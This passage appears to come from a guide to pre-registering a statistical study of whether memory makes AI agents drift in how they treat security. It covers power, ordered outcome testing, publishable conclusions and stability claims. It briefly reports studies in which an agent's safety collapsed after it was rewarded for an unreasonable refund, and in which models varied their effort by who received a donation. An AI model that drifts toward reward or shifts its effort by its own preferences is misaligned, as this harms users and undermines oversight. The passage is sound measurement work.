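Testing all sixty measures takes more than twice as many agents as testing one, and each agent has to work for four weeks. The larger study has an 80% chance of detecting a drift of this size in any given measure, while a study with one primary outcome has that chance only for that outcome. If the primary outcome is security and memory changes honesty instead, the smaller study will probably miss the change.

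The last row of the table suits a stricter claim, that memory changed both what agents say about security and what they do. No correction is necessary, because one false positive can't establish the claim. But according to the FDA guidance, two independent outcomes with 80% power each give only a 64% chance of success on both. Raising the power for each outcome to about 90% brings that chance back to about 80%.

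The illustration has 70 agents per arm so that it can also detect stability. If memory has no effect, the study has about an 80% chance of showing that any average difference is smaller than ten points. More test tasks would be a poor substitute for more agents. With fifty tasks per round, chance variation in an agent's choices contributes a standard deviation of at most 10 points. Removing it completely would cut the total standard deviation from 20 points to about 17, which would reduce the number of agents needed by only a quarter.

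### Secondary and exploratory outcomes

Secondary outcomes support further claims if the primary outcome succeeds. One way to control their error rate is to test them in a fixed order, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first one that isn't significant. The team could register this order:

1. The average refusal rate in the other 20 refusal categories, which should fall.
2. The security scale of the questionnaire, which should rise.
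3. The percentage of test tasks in which agents follow their instructions, which should fall.

The team tests the primary outcome first, then the other three in order, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. This limits the chance of any false finding among the four outcomes to 5%. A false finding is a significant result on an outcome that memory doesn't affect. The first such outcome in the order has only a 5% chance of being significant, and if it isn't, the team doesn't test the later ones.

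The drawback is that if one outcome is not significant, the team cannot claim a change in any outcome after it. The FDA guidance gives an example in which the first p-value is 0.59 and the second is 0.001. If these were the p-values for refusals and the security scale, the team could not claim a change in the security scale. Holm's method would have allowed that claim, but it would have required stronger evidence for a fall in refusals unless both of the other secondary outcomes were already significant. The order above makes sense if the team cares most about refusals, because a fall there could do the most harm.

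European regulators have their own guideline, the EMA's *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials*. Such rules exist because a company can profit from a false claim that its drug works. A laboratory that wants to publish a striking finding of drift has a similar, if weaker, incentive.

The exploratory tier contains the remaining 54 measures: 19 values, 15 persona traits and the 20 other refusal categories, counted separately. The FDA guidance doesn't require a correction for exploratory outcomes, because researchers generally don't use them to support conclusions. A drift team should still control the false discovery rate, at 10% for example, so that it wastes fewer new agents on following up false positives.

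The team can also report scores for each of the five security topics and for every week, without p-values. Weekly scores could reveal a sudden change. In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a customer-service agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

### What the team may publish

The registration can include the wording of the conclusion for each possible result, with blanks for the numbers. This prevents the team from finding a more exciting way to describe a weak result. The table fills in the blanks with invented numbers.

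| Result | Sentence the team may publish |
|---|---|
| The primary outcome is positive | "After four weeks of work, GPT-OSS-120B agents with memory took the protective option more often than agents without it, by 9 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 16)." |
| The primary outcome is inconclusive, with exploratory findings | "The study did not detect an effect of memory on the security-first index (5 points, 95% interval −2 to 12), but an important effect remains possible. Two of 54 exploratory measures differed between the arms and need testing in new agents." |
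| A measurement check fails | "The security-first index did not respond to a change that the researchers planted, so the study cannot show whether memory changed how agents treat security." |

The positive result supports a claim about one model and one memory system. It doesn't establish that the difference reaches ten points, because the interval includes smaller values. With 70 agents per arm, the observed difference would have to be about 17 points for the whole interval to lie above ten. If the index fell significantly, the team would report drift in the opposite direction and state that its prediction was wrong.

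When the primary outcome is inconclusive, exploratory findings can't replace it in the title or the abstract's main claim. An earlier draft of the FDA guidance, quoted by the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, warns that analyses chosen after a trial has failed "do not yield definitive results". Such analyses can still suggest hypotheses for a new study.

For the planted-change check, the team makes three copies of each of twenty agents with memory, after recording the agents' final scores. It adds six notes about a costly data breach to one copy, six about annoyance at security procedures to another, and six on neutral subjects to the third. The index has to be at least ten points higher with the breach notes than with the neutral notes, and at least ten points lower with the annoyance notes.

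The FDA guideline on control groups defines assay sensitivity as a study's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. According to the guideline, finding a difference shows that a trial had this ability, but failing to find one generally doesn't. In a drift study, a faulty measure could also produce a difference, so the illustrative plan allows no conclusion in either direction if a check fails.

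### Why a null result does not show stability

A nonsignificant result may only mean that the study was too small. Slama and colleagues found no effect of preferences on two sets of complex agent tasks, and warn that they could have missed small effects. On the larger set, they compared five preferred recipients with five disliked ones, using 53 tasks and five runs per task and recipient, or 1,325 runs per group. Even if the runs were independent and half succeeded, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. The experiment could not have detected an effect as small as the one on reading questions, which was less than one point.

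Later work suggests that preferences can affect some agent tasks. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models persisted at a task for different lengths of time depending on who would receive the resulting donation.

To claim stability, the team needs an interval that excludes every important change. Suppose the difference between the arms is 1 point, with a 90% interval from −5 to 7. This interval lies within the registered limits of −10 and 10, so the team may report that any average effect of memory on the security-first index was smaller than 10 percentage points. If the true effect were 10 points or more in either direction, a team using this rule would wrongly make that claim at most 5% of the time.

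Even then, the claim covers only the average. Memory could make half the agents 15 points more protective and the other half 15 points less protective without changing the average. The team should plot every agent's change and compare the spread in the two arms. A wider spread in the memory arm would suggest that memory changes agents in different directions, depending on what they remember.
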